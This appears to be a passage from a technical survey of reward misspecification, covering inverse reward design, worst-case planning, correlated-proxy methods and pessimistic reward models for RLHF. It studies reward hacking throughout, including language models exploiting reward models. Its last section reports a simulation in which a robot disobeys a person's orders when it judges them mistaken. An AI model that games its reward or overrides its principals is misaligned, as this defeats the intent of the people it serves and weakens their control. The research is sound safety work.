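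Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same vector φ₀ to every trajectory's features on the design map leaves both versions of the posterior unchanged. The shift does not change which trajectory is best, so φ̃ becomes φ̃ + φ₀. The numerator and the normaliser both gain a factor of exp(β wᵀφ₀), which cancels. If Alice's map had ten more steps before the two routes divide, both scores would fall by 10 and the posterior would still be 0.79.

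Without the normaliser, the robot would favour any weights that raise the score of whatever it observed, including weights that raise the score of everything. The normaliser makes the posterior depend only on the differences between behaviours' scores, but this means that a planner looking for the worst case among several weight vectors has to choose a common reference point for them.

### The Lavaland experiments

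Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on random grid maps in which neighbouring cells tended to have the same terrain. The design maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared a robot that maximised the proxy literally with robots that used either approximation to the posterior and then planned for the worst case in a sample of weight vectors. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

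The first two tests gave the robot a separate indicator for each terrain, and the proxy weights were random. In one, lava was a new terrain with its own indicator, as in Alice's case. The other had two sensors that each reported grass, dirt or target. The sensors always agreed on the design maps, but on the test maps the first reported lava as grass and the second reported it as the target. A robot that takes the proxy weights literally and relies on the second sensor may head for the lava. Under inverse reward design, weights on either sensor explain the design behaviour equally well, so the robot can't tell which sensor to trust. It then plans for the worst case and goes to a target that both sensors report as the target.

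In both tests, the robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot. But the designer had made their task easier by supplying all the relevant indicators, including one for a terrain she had not foreseen.

In the next two tests, each cell instead had 50 numerical features, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depended on the terrain. The designer had in mind rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and she again forgot lava. In one test, a linear regression predicted these rewards from the raw features of 1,000 example cells. In the other, a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the three known terrains, and the proxy put a weight on each class.

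With raw features, the results were much like those of the simpler tests. The robot had no lava indicator, but many weight vectors that fit the design behaviour gave very different rewards to cells with the features of lava. This uncertainty was enough to make the planner avoid those cells.

All the methods did much worse with the classifier. The literal robot did worse because there was a good chance that at least one lava cell would be classified as the target. Inverse reward design had a harder inference problem because the proxy was no longer a linear function of the features. It had to find linear weights that reproduced the behaviour and also estimate the uncertainty in those weights. A good posterior over the weights may therefore offer little protection if the features obscure what matters.

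The share of runs that touch lava is a narrow measure of success, because a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The experiments also test the inference and the cautious planner together. None of the experiments used a reward designed by a person, which one reviewer considered the main thing to improve.

### One proxy for each environment

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, did test the idea with people. Their aim was to make rewards easier to write. A designer normally looks for one set of weights that works on all her training maps, and a change that fixes the behaviour on one map often spoils it on another. Ratner and colleagues let her write a different proxy for each map and combine them afterwards by multiplying the likelihoods:

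P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) · Πᵢ P(w̃ᵢ | w, M̃ᵢ).

This assumes that, given the true weights, each proxy depends only on its own map.

Suppose Alice writes (−1, −2, 0) for the map with routes A and B, and (−1, −0.5, −10) for the map with routes C and D. The vectors have different weights for grass and lava, but the robot treats the first only as evidence that A is better than B, and the second only as evidence that D is better than C. Alice therefore doesn't need to write one vector that is right on both maps. With the same four candidates as before, the posterior probability is 79% for a grass weight of −2 and 99.8% for a lava weight of −10.

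In the first study, 30 people used sliders to set weights for five grid worlds, either one world at a time or all together. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm, which had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Averaged over the two studies, designing one proxy per environment took 51.4% less time than designing for all the environments together. The resulting behaviour had 69.8% less regret on new environments, and participants rated the process as easier.

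Some of this improvement might have come from treating written rewards as evidence, rather than from having people write a separate reward for each environment. To check this, Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the single reward that participants had designed for all the environments together. This reduced the reward's regret in the grid worlds, which supports the basic idea of inverse reward design, although separate proxies still did significantly better. The robot planned with the average of the posterior in these tests, so the gain did not depend on worst-case planning.

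Further studies in grid worlds showed when dividing the problem helps. With five terrains in total, separate design was better when each map contained three or four of them. The two processes performed about equally when every map contained all five, so that the designer had to balance everything each time, and when each map contained only two, where the trade-offs were simple. With three, seven or nine maps instead of five, separate design no longer saved a significant amount of time, but it still led to lower regret.

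Ratner and colleagues showed participants the correct trajectory on each map and asked them to find weights that produced it. This made regret measurable, but it meant that participants did not have to decide what they wanted, which is one source of mistakes in real reward design. The participants also knew in advance which features mattered, so the studies did not test what happens when a designer overlooks one.

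### Asking the designer to choose among proxies

A proxy that works well on the design map shows only which behaviour is best there, not how the designer would rank the others. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues get this information by restricting her choice of proxy (*Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018).

In their example, Alice wants a program to book cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the weights until the program picks the best available flight, a $7 nonstop one. She never penalises overnight flights, because the program never wrongly picks one. The program then asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick an $8 daytime flight and one that would pick a $6 overnight flight. Neither would pick her favourite. Layovers aside, the overnight flight is as bad to her as a $9 daytime one, so she chooses the first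 reward function, and the program learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

A perfectly reliable designer who chooses once from four proxies can give any of four answers, but if she compares them in pairs, her answers can reveal any of the 24 possible rankings. The program selects each question by its information gain, as Bıyık and colleagues do for comparisons between trajectories, and updates its posterior with the same likelihood as inverse reward design. The normaliser is now a sum over the few proxies in the question, so it takes much less computation.

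Mindermann and colleagues tested this on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10 × 10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects. A simulated designer answered 20 questions in one environment, and the program then planned in 100 new ones. On the first question, a large set of proxies was best because it quickly identified the best behaviour. After as few as five questions, small random sets led to lower regret than asking the designer to choose from all the proxies each time. Choosing the sets by information gain reduced regret further.

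They also tried questions in which the designer sets one, two or three weights herself and the program fixes the others. These questions worked well even with one free weight, and also worked when the true reward was quadratic and the written rewards were linear.

The simulated designer made errors with β = 0.5, and the inference assumed the same value. The results therefore don't show how the method would perform if the program assumed the wrong value for her reliability. Mindermann and colleagues warn that β may need tuning for each application. If it is too low, the program learns slowly, and if it is too high, the program may treat her mistakes as stronger evidence than they are.

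Better questions cannot reveal the lava weight if the training map has no lava, because all the proxies in a question run on that map, a limitation Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, therefore collects the environments that the robot encounters during use and asks the questions there. The designer answers each question separately for every environment in a batch, and the posterior from one batch becomes the prior for the next. In tests on 12 × 12 grids, the method adapted quickly to new features. The robot still has to get through its first encounter with lava before anyone can answer a question about it, so Liampas combines the method with cautious planning.

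### Combining rewards that conflict

Multiplying likelihoods works if the model behind each one is roughly right, but a wrong model can produce high confidence in a false conclusion. Suppose the robot considers lava weights of 0 and −10 equally likely. One source of evidence favours route C, through the lava, and another favours route D, around it. If lava is harmless, a noisily rational chooser with β = 1 picks C with probability 0.9975 and D with probability 0.0025. If lava is harmful, she picks C with probability 0.0000008 and almost always picks D. Multiplying the likelihoods gives a probability of 99.97% that lava is harmless, even though the two sources contradict each other. This happens because choosing D by mistake loses only 6 units of reward, so it is much more likely than choosing C by mistake, which loses 14.

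Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that a robot in this position should become less certain. In their example, Alice tells a robot that she wants avocado toast, but her past choices suggest that she prefers cake. At least one method of inferring her preferences has gone wrong, but the robot does not know which.

Their method, multitask inverse reward design, infers weights from the behaviour that each reward produces. It draws a random fraction b, simulates a set of trajectories in which that fraction comes from the first reward and the rest from the second, and finds weights that would explain the whole set. Repeating this with different values of b gives a distribution over weights.

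Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that every weight vector in this distribution leads to feature expectations on the line between those of the two original rewards. If one reward selects C and the other D, these expectations run from (6, 0, 2) to (12, 0, 0), with (9, 0, 1) halfway. Optimising any of these vectors therefore earns at least as much true reward as optimising the worse of the two originals, which earns −26 here. Both results assume that the robot plans with the same degree of randomness as the model used to infer the weights.

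This method treats any behaviour on which the two rewards agree as correct, which is a mistake if both are wrong in the same way. A second version also considers every weight vector formed by taking each weight from one reward or the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the two versions in a simulated kitchen, where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. One reward gave 3 for cake and 1 for pasta, and the other gave 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. The robot's planner penalised actions that would make it harder to satisfy other plausible rewards later.

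With the first version, the robot made dough, which kept cake and toast possible but ruled out pasta, an option neither reward would have selected. With the second version, it left the flour alone, because taking both zeros gives a vector that rewards only pasta. Making dough is better if one of the two rewards is right, and leaving the flour alone is better if each reward has a separate mistake. The method cannot determine which kind of mistake is more likely.

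### Objections to the model

The inference depends heavily on which map the robot believes Alice used. Suppose she designed the reward on the map with routes C and D, where a lava weight of 0 sends the robot through the lava. A designer who intended a weight of −10 would write 0 on that map less than once in a million times, so the robot would be almost certain that lava is harmless. If the robot wrongly believed she had used the map with routes A and B, the same 0 would leave the probability that lava is harmless at 50%.

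On the podcast AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan asked Hadfield-Menell how to specify this environment in practice. Hadfield-Menell said it can be the setting in which developers tested the system, such as a warehouse full of mock living rooms for a household robot, in which case the developers have a record of it. He said it can also be the situations the designer had in mind, which the robot has to estimate. The second option covers more cases but adds another uncertain inference.

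He also pointed out that people choose test environments partly to show what they care about, so the choice is itself evidence, which the model leaves out. Filan raised the related problem that a designer who knew how the robot would interpret her weights might write different ones. Hadfield-Menell replied that a designer who realises something is missing from the design environment would do best to add it there. He intends the model for cases where people have not thought that far ahead.

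Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer's mistakes, which leaves out systematic bias, is simple and was not tested with people. Suppose Alice consistently underestimates the damage to a lawn when she watches the robot. She would then let it cross too much grass on every map. If she wrote a proxy reward for each of five maps, the method of Ratner and colleagues would treat the five proxies as independent evidence, and the robot would become more confident in the wrong grass weight.

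The paper also describes planning as a bottleneck, because the robot has to solve a planning problem for each proxy it considers. Later work reduced the amount of planning. Hadfield-Menell notes that the robot can compute the behaviour of the sampled proxies once and reuse it, which leaves one new planning problem per candidate weight vector. Mindermann and colleagues restrict most of their questions to a pool of 100 proxies and compute the trajectories in advance, so the program does no planning while the designer answers. Both methods still require an environment in which the robot can plan many times.

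Someone who prefers to settle the weights first could object that inference makes the robot harder to predict. Filan compared the text editor Emacs, which does what he types, with Google, which infers what he means. He finds Emacs easier to reason about and would want the same of a powerful AI system. Hadfield-Menell answered that in complex settings "often predictable means predictably bad", and that Emacs can safely be literal because it can do far fewer things. Alice can predict exactly what the literal robot will do on the deployment map only if she knows that the map contains lava.

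With inverse reward design, the robot can infer that Alice's zero weight is uninformative, but not that lava is dangerous. As Hadfield-Menell remarked on AXRP, the unknown terrain could just as well be a magic carpet that carries the robot to its target. The robot's estimate for such terrain stays at its prior value, so a robot that maximises expected reward might still drive into the lava.

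## The view that an agent should plan for the worst weights the proxy allows

A robot that doesn't know whether the weight on each lava cell is 0 or −10 can compare routes by their lowest possible scores. Route C scores −6 if the weight is 0 and −26 if it is −10, while route D scores −12 either way, so the robot takes D. It would also take D if the weight could be −10 or +10, but a robot that maximised expected reward would then take C, because those two weights average to 0.

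In worst-case planning, the agent considers a set of weight vectors and chooses the behaviour whose lowest reward over the set is highest. If the set contains the true weights w*, the true reward cannot fall below that lowest reward. This guarantee requires no probabilities over the weights, so a poor prior does not weaken it. The set is hard to choose because a small one may leave out w*, while a very large one can give every behaviour a very low worst-case reward.

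### Matching an expert under every weight vector

An agent can get a performance guarantee by staying close to an expert who already behaves well. Abbeel and Ng showed that an agent that matches the expert's feature expectations within ε loses at most ε relative to the expert, whichever weight vector of length at most 1 is the true one.

Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert leads all the policies found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weight vector of length at most 1 gives the expert a lead of more than ε. For each such weight vector, at least one of the policies found then does nearly as well as the expert, though it may be a different policy for different weights. The designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or the agent can choose one at random at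 the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features within ε of the expert's.

The agent has to estimate the expert's average features from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that, for k features and a failure probability of δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. For three features, a 5% chance of failure and an error of a tenth of the largest possible feature total, this comes to about 2,900. The number is a worst-case bound, so far fewer may do in practice.

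The guarantee weakens gradually if the feature list is incomplete. When the true reward includes a part that the features cannot express, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest magnitude of that part in any state. This bound still allows a large loss if the missing part is the penalty for lava. A robot that counts only steps and grass could match an expert's twelve dirt steps with twelve steps that include lava.

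Matching also copies the expert's faults. Suppose a careless demonstrator on the deployment map takes fourteen steps and crosses one grass cell and one lava cell. A robot that matches her features earns −26 under the true weights, although route D would earn −12.

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoid this by treating the problem as a game. One player picks the policy and the other picks the weights:

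max over π of min over w of w·(μ(π) − μ(expert)).

If the second player may choose any vector of length at most 1, the minimum is −‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖₂, because the worst weights point directly against the difference in features. The best policy is the one whose features are closest to the expert's, as in feature matching. Syed and Schapire instead assume that the designer knows the sign of each weight. Suppose steps, grass and lava each carry a penalty, and the three penalties add up to 1. Route D has two fewer steps, one fewer grass cell and one fewer lava cell than the careless demonstration, so it beats the demonstrator by at least 1 whatever the penalties are.

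The value of this game is never negative if the agent can reproduce the expert's behaviour, since doing so gives a difference of zero whatever the weights are. Knowing the signs of the weights lets the agent do better than the expert, but the guarantee fails if a sign is wrong.

### Planning over sampled weights

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose lava experiments had no expert, describe two ways to plan for the worst of the weight vectors sampled from their posterior. The first takes the minimum once for the whole trajectory:

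ξ* = argmax over ξ of min over w of wᵀφ(ξ).

The second takes it separately at each time step:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of Σₜ min over w of wᵀφ(sₜ).

The per-step version is more cautious, because the worst weights can change from one step to the next. Suppose one sampled vector penalises lava by 10 and ice by 0, and another penalises ice by 10 and lava by 0. Ignoring any penalty for each step, a route with one cell of each scores −10 under the trajectory version and −20 under the per-step version, although no single sampled vector gives −20. The per-step version is also easier to compute, because it assigns each state a fixed reward and so works with ordinary planning methods. The trajectory version can't be split into a reward per state, so it needs a different method, such as linear programming.

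In a preliminary comparison, the per-step version was substantially more robust, and this choice mattered more than any other they tested. They suggest that sampling explains the difference. The per-step version works if, for each dangerous terrain, at least one sampled weight vector gives it a bad weight, whereas the trajectory version needs a single vector that gives every dangerous terrain a bad weight.

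The gap can be large. Suppose there are five unknown terrains, and each sampled vector independently has a 50% chance of penalising each one. With ten samples, the probability that every terrain is penalised in at least one sample is 99.5%, but the probability that at least one sample penalises all five is only 27%. The extra caution of the per-step rule therefore partly makes up for having too few samples.

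### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Adding the same vector to the features of every option can change the choice of a worst-case planner, but not that of a planner that maximises expected reward. Suppose two actions have features φ₁ = (1, 4) and φ₂ = (2, 0), and the weight vector is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The first action scores 1 or 4 and the second scores 2 or 0, so their lowest scores are 1 and 0, and the worst-case planner picks the first. If (0, 4) is added to both feature vectors, the lowest scores become 1 and 2, and the planner picks the second.

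Subtracting φ₂ from both feature vectors gives (−1, 4) and (0, 0). The lowest scores become −1 and 0, so the planner picks the second action. The actions themselves are the same, but the subtraction lowers both scores by 2 under one weight vector and by 0 under the other, which changes which action has the better worst case. An action whose features are all zero scores 0 under all weights, so another action can beat it only by scoring above 0 under every weight vector.

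Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the zero of a feature is usually arbitrary, so the planner has to compare each reward with a reference point. They tried three different ones.

The first is the initial state. If its features are set to zero, a robot with very uncertain rewards will tend to stay where it is. The second is the average features the robot produces on the design map, which makes the robot fall back on behaviour similar to what the designer saw. The third is the logarithm of the normaliser in the noisily rational model, log ∫ exp(wᵀφ(ξ)) dξ, computed separately for each weight vector. Subtracting it turns each score into the log-probability of the trajectory under that vector, so a trajectory scores highly if it compares well with the alternatives under every weight vector.

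The table applies these to Alice's deployment map, with possible lava weights of 0 and −10 and the robot starting on dirt. It adds route C as a deliberately bad reference point.

| Reference point | Lowest score of C | Lowest score of D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −26 | −12 | D |
| The starting cell, subtracted at each step | −20 | 0 | D |
| Route A, from the design map | −18 | −4 | D |
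| Log of the normaliser | −14 | −6 | D |
| Route C | 0 | −6 | C |

When route C is the reference, the robot drives through the lava, because route D's reward would be 6 lower than C's if lava were harmless. Planning for the worst case therefore favours whatever behaviour the designer chose as the reference, and its safety depends on that choice.

The design-map average worked best in the comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their design and test maps, since the robot could usually find a path on the test map much like those from the design map. They expect the right choice of reference to depend on the situation. The design-map average would offer less guidance on a map where nothing resembles the design behaviour.

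Even with a good reference point, a worst-case planner avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If each lava cell were actually worth +5, Alice's robot would get 16 less reward by taking route D instead of C. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. They expect that asking the designer about such cases will be a better use of the posterior than avoiding them all.

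### Limiting the set by correlation

Sampling from a posterior requires a model of how the designer made her mistakes. Another way to limit the set is to assume that the proxy is at least somewhat right about familiar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* makes this assumption precise. It argues that designers picture a typical range of behaviour and choose a reward that tracks their goal within that range. In the traffic task, average speed stands in reasonably well for commute time as long as people drive normally.

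The definition compares the two rewards on the behaviour of a base policy, also called a reference policy. Running this policy visits each pair of state and action with some frequency, and the resulting distribution is the policy's occupancy measure. A proxy R̃ is r-correlated with the true reward R if, over this distribution,

E[ (R̃ − mean of R̃)/σ_R̃ · (R − mean of R)/σ_R ] = r, with r > 0.

Requiring r to be positive excludes rewards that were never sensible. Maximising the negative of the true reward would have terrible results, but *Correlated Proxies* does not count this as reward hacking because that reward was never a proxy. The definition does not limit how far the proxy and true rewards may differ in states the base policy never visits. According to the paper, this is necessary because in many realistic failures the proxy is wrong by a very large amount in a few states.

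Suppose a reference robot spends 79% of its steps on dirt, 20% on grass and 1% on lava. Alice's proxy gives each step on these terrains a penalty of 1, 3 and 1, respectively, while her true weights give penalties of 1, 3 and 11. The correlation between the proxy and true penalties over the robot's steps is about 0.60. If the robot never touched lava, the correlation would be exactly 1 whatever the true lava weight, so a high correlation is reassuring only about the terrain that the reference policy visits.

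*Correlated Proxies* therefore adds a penalty for leaving familiar territory. Its method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where

χ²(π‖ref) = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1

and the μ's are the occupancy measures of the new policy and the reference policy. The penalty becomes very large if the new policy spends much of its time where the reference policy rarely goes. Route C has a third of its steps on lava, 33 times the reference robot's share, and its χ² is 10.7. Route D stays on dirt and has a χ² of 0.27.

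Developers of language models usually penalise differences in action probabilities instead. That penalty can miss cases where one unusual action leads to a long stay in unfamiliar states. Comparing occupancy measures also takes into account the states that follow an action.

### Planning against every correlated reward

ORPO still optimises the one proxy it receives. Liu and colleagues plan for the worst reward among all those that have correlation r with the proxy. They fix the mean and standard deviation of these rewards under the reference policy, which they can do without changing the best policy. After rescaling to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the objective is

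max over π of min over R of E_π[R],

where R ranges over every reward with correlation r to the proxy.

The inner minimum has an exact solution with a simple geometric explanation. Each reward in the set is a sum of two parts, rR̃ + √(1 − r²)·N, where N has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The first part is known. The worst choice of N points directly against the change in occupancy that the new policy brings. The squared size of this change is χ², of which E_π[R̃]² lies along the proxy and is already accounted for. This leaves

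r·E_π[R̃] − √(1 − r²) · √( χ²(π‖ref) − E_π[R̃]² ).

If the true reward belongs to the set and the new policy never goes where the reference policy doesn't, this expression is a lower bound on the new policy's improvement, in standard deviations, over the reference policy. A policy with a positive score therefore cannot be hacking the reward in the sense of *Correlated Proxies*.

For Alice's robot, the expression gives +0.20 for route D and −2.28 for route C. Both are averages per step, so route length does not affect the comparison. Only two rewards satisfy all the constraints in this small example. The true reward gives −11 for a lava step and −1 for a dirt step, while the other gives +8.75 for lava and −1.25 for dirt. The correlation alone does not determine whether lava should be penalized or rewarded, and the worst-case rule assumes it should be penalized.

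### The linear version and its non-negative weights

The full set contains many implausible rewards, because it allows a separate value for each pair of state and action. Liu and colleagues narrow it by assuming that the reward is linear in known features, θᵀφ(s, a). They then minimize over feature weights θ that satisfy the same conditions on correlation, mean and variance. They also require every weight to be non-negative, so the worst case cannot reverse the sign of a feature that the designer considers good. They call this method Linear Max-Min and the unrestricted one Max-Min.

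To find the worst weights quickly, the method first whitens the features. It replaces φ with φ̃ = Q^(−1/2)φ, where Q is the average of φφᵀ under the reference policy, so that the new features are uncorrelated and equal in scale. It can then calculate each weight separately, and it sets any negative result to zero.

This step changes the meaning of the constraint. For the reward to stay the same, the new weights must be θ̃ = Q^(1/2)θ. The paper requires θ̃ ≥ 0 without comment, but this is equivalent to θ ≥ 0 only if Q is diagonal, meaning the average product of any two different features is zero.

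Suppose there are two features and Q^(1/2) has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The whitened weights (1, 0) pass the test, but they correspond to original weights of about (1.33, −0.67). The worst case can therefore penalise a feature that was supposed to be good, and the planner guards against rewards that the designer had ruled out. If the off-diagonal entries are −0.5 instead, the original weights (1, 0) become whitened weights (1, −0.5) and fail the test. The planner then ignores some rewards that the designer had allowed, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

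The same issue affects the interpretation of the results. Liu and colleagues present the worst-case weights as a way to identify which features an agent could exploit, and they name headway as the most exposed feature in the traffic task. Only whitened weights must have squares that sum to 1. The paper reports eight weight vectors over the proxy's own features for the traffic and pandemic tasks, and in seven of them the squares sum to between 0.92 and 1.03. The reported weights are therefore probably whitened, so each one applies to a mixture of features. A designer would have to convert them back to weights on the original features before using them to repair her proxy.

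### Results on traffic and pandemic control

Liu and colleagues trained every policy on the proxy reward alone, using the traffic and pandemic tasks described earlier. They compared their two methods with ORPO. All three use a neural network to estimate how often each policy visits a given state and action. Since the original ORPO code barely trained this network, they also ran a version with full training, ORPO*.

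The table gives averages in standard deviations, with the reference policy at 0. The last two columns give the worst case over linear rewards, first using the proxy's features and then using the true reward's features.

| Task | Method | True reward | Worst case, any reward | Worst case, proxy's features | Worst case, true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | ORPO | 16.91 | −19,600 | −0.69 | −0.83 |
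| Traffic | ORPO* | 10.26 | −13,500 | −0.44 | −0.45 |
| Traffic | Max-Min | 12.70 | −268 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Traffic | Linear Max-Min | 16.46 | −11,900 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Pandemic | ORPO | −1.04 | −5,310,000 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Pandemic | ORPO* | 1.18 | −4,460,000 | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| Pandemic | Max-Min | 1.25 | −63 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Pandemic | Linear Max-Min | 3.65 | −682,000 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

Max-Min greatly improves the unrestricted worst case, but it remains far below zero. For traffic, the bound guarantees only that the true reward is no more than 268 standard deviations below that of the reference policy. This does not rule out reward hacking, even though the policy did much better than the reference. The unrestricted figures also leave out states and actions that the reference policy never visited, where the worst case has no limit. In the traffic task, ORPO spent about 0.04% of its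 time in these states and actions, and the two new methods spent none.

Linear Max-Min is the only method with a positive worst case, and only when its features are correct. Wrong features lower its worst case from 0.20 to −0.12 for traffic and from 0.65 to −0.17 for the pandemic, so it no longer guarantees an improvement over the reference policy. Max-Min's worst case stays the same because it assumes no features. It is then slightly better than Linear Max-Min's on traffic but much worse on the pandemic.

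Before rescaling, Linear Max-Min's pandemic scores were −5.93 under the proxy and −9.90 under the true reward. The two rewards differ only in political cost, which the proxy omits, so the policy incurred about 4 units of political cost that Linear Max-Min could not take into account. Max-Min incurred no political cost but did worse on the other features and scored −11.01. The reference policy scored −12.01 and ORPO −12.84.

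ORPO scored highest on the true reward for traffic, slightly ahead of Linear Max-Min. A policy that performs well in the worst case gives up some reward in other cases, and the true reward was not the worst case here. Liu and colleagues also tested the policies on 1,000 random weight vectors at each of several correlation levels. Max-Min had the highest average and lowest variance over a wide range of levels, while Linear Max-Min did best near the levels used to train it.

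All of this depends on r, which the designer doesn't know. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.7 for the pandemic. Max-Min was very sensitive to r and beat the reference policy's true reward at only two of the nine values for traffic and three for the pandemic. In the traffic task, it scored −750 at the chosen value but −1,337 at 0.9, below the reference policy's −1,004.

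Setting r too low makes the policy guard against rewards that nobody would intend, while setting it too high makes the policy rely too much on the proxy. The paper suggests estimating r from a sample of states and actions whose true reward someone can supply, then planning with the low end of the confidence interval. In Alice's case, that sample would need to include lava.

### Pessimistic rewards for language models

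Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an extra linear layer that turns its last internal features into a score. The score is again wᵀφ(ξ), where φ(ξ) now contains thousands of unnamed features of the response ξ.

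The preference data determine some directions of w well and others poorly. One can describe this by an ellipsoid around the estimated weights ŵ:

(w − ŵ)ᵀΛ(w − ŵ) ≤ ρ².

The matrix Λ has large entries for features on which the data are informative, and ρ sets the overall size of the set. If x is the response's feature vector minus that of a reference response, its lowest reward over the ellipsoid is

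ŵᵀx − ρ√(xᵀΛ⁻¹x).

In this pessimistic reward, the first term is the usual estimate, and the second is a penalty that grows as the response moves in directions where the data provide little information.

The agent's choice depends on the size of the set, which ρ controls. Suppose Alice's robot estimates the weights as (−1, −2, 0), uses route A as the reference, and has a Λ with diagonal entries of 100, 25 and 1, so it knows little about lava. Route C scores 2 − 2.01ρ and route D scores −4 − 0.4ρ, so the robot avoids the lava only if ρ is above about 3.7. The developer can derive a value of ρ from theory if the data follow the assumed model of human choices, but usually has to tune it for real preference data.

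Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply a related penalty to the internal features of a reward model. They train the model to compress those features, keeping what helps predict people's preferences and discarding the rest, such as the length of a response. They then compare responses from before and after reinforcement learning. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 judged to be exploiting the reward model consistently lay far from the cluster of ordinary ones.

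They measure this distance as √((h − m)ᵀC⁻¹(h − m)), where h is the compressed feature vector of a response, and m and C are the mean and covariance of such vectors before reinforcement learning. The distance has the same form as the penalty above, and Miao and colleagues prove that subtracting their version of the penalty during training is equivalent to maximising a pessimistic reward. GPT-4 preferred the responses of models trained with the compressed reward model to those of models trained with a standard one, and adding the penalty improved the results further.

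The distance can also help detect when the model has begun to exploit the reward. If the compressed features follow a normal distribution, about 1% of ordinary responses will exceed a known threshold, so a much larger share during training suggests exploitation. But a response can also be unusual because it is better than anything the original model wrote. The penalty discourages such responses too, just as worst-case planning steers a robot away from a pot of gold.

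Training several reward models and combining their scores is a way to represent uncertainty that takes less computation. Taking the lowest score for each response would be worst-case planning over a few sampled rewards. Liu and colleagues tested a milder version that averages the scores of five small reward models trained from different random seeds. They measured the resulting policy's true score with a much larger reward model. The ensemble raised that score from 15.97 for the original model to 16.12. Max-Min and ORPO, each using a single small reward model, reached 16.32 and 16.51.

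The order of the last two again reflects the tradeoff in being cautious, since Max-Min had the better worst case, at −0.10 against −1.84. The ensemble's weak result is evidence against averaging the scores, but it doesn't show how using the lowest score would have performed. All five reward models also started from the same pre-trained network. If its features don't capture some fault in a response, all five are likely to miss it, and their agreement will look like confidence.

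## The view that the features matter more than the weights

The views described so far differ on how a robot should treat the written weights, but they all assume that some weighted sum of the listed features expresses what Alice wants. If no such sum exists, the robot cannot arrive at the right reward by correcting the weights, inferring them or guarding against the worst of them.

We can write the true reward as

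r*(ξ) = w*ᵀφ(ξ) + ψ(ξ),

where ψ(ξ) is whatever the weighted sum leaves out. Suppose Alice's list contains only steps and grass cells. Routes C and D then have features (6, 0) and (12, 0), and ψ is −20 for C, which crosses two lava cells, and 0 for D. ψ can also be nonzero when the list is complete but the true reward doesn't simply add the features up, as with the hot robot that sets grass alight.

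Earlier results showed that gaps in the feature list can cause harm. An omitted attribute can fall without limit under some conditions, and Linear Max-Min lost its guarantee when its features were wrong. The problem is milder when a feature is on the list but people neglect it, because the robot can ask about it.

### More data can make the robot surer of the wrong weights

Suppose a robot that counts only steps and grass watches Alice choose between C and D. It considers step weights of −1 and −0.1 equally likely and takes β to be 1. Alice's true step weight is −1, and she chooses D because of the lava, but the robot only sees her take twelve steps instead of six. This choice has a probability of 0.25% under a step weight of −1 and 35% under −0.1. After one such choice, the robot is 99.3% sure that the weight is −0.1. After three, the odds in favor of −0.1 are almost three million to one.

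With a grass weight of −2, the robot would now take up to twenty extra steps to avoid one grass cell, though Alice would want it to take at most two. It also hasn't learned to avoid lava. If the next map offers a six-step route on dirt and a five-step route with two steps through lava, the robot takes the lava route because it scores −0.5 against −0.6.

Bayesian updating only compares the candidates with each other. As evidence accumulates, the posterior concentrates on the candidate whose predictions are closest to the observed choices, even if every candidate predicts them badly. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) object that such methods infer which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. The false certainty weakens other safeguards. When the posterior over the weights is narrow, a robot has little reason to ask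 questions, and the worst case is close to the average.

### Obedience when the feature list is wrong

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a person giving orders to a robot that can disobey. Each round offers ten actions, each with ten random features, and an action's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights but is only noisily rational, with a β of 0.5, and so makes mistakes. The robot finds the weights that make all the orders so far most probable, then takes the action that scores highest under them. Milli and colleagues measured how often the robot obeyed and how much more reward it earned than a robot that always obeys.

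With the right feature list, the robot earned more reward by sometimes disobeying than by always obeying, because it could use evidence from many orders to recognise the person's mistakes. Extra features made it more obedient, but it still approached the largest possible gain. Missing features made it less obedient than it should have been, and it could then earn less reward than a robot that always obeys.

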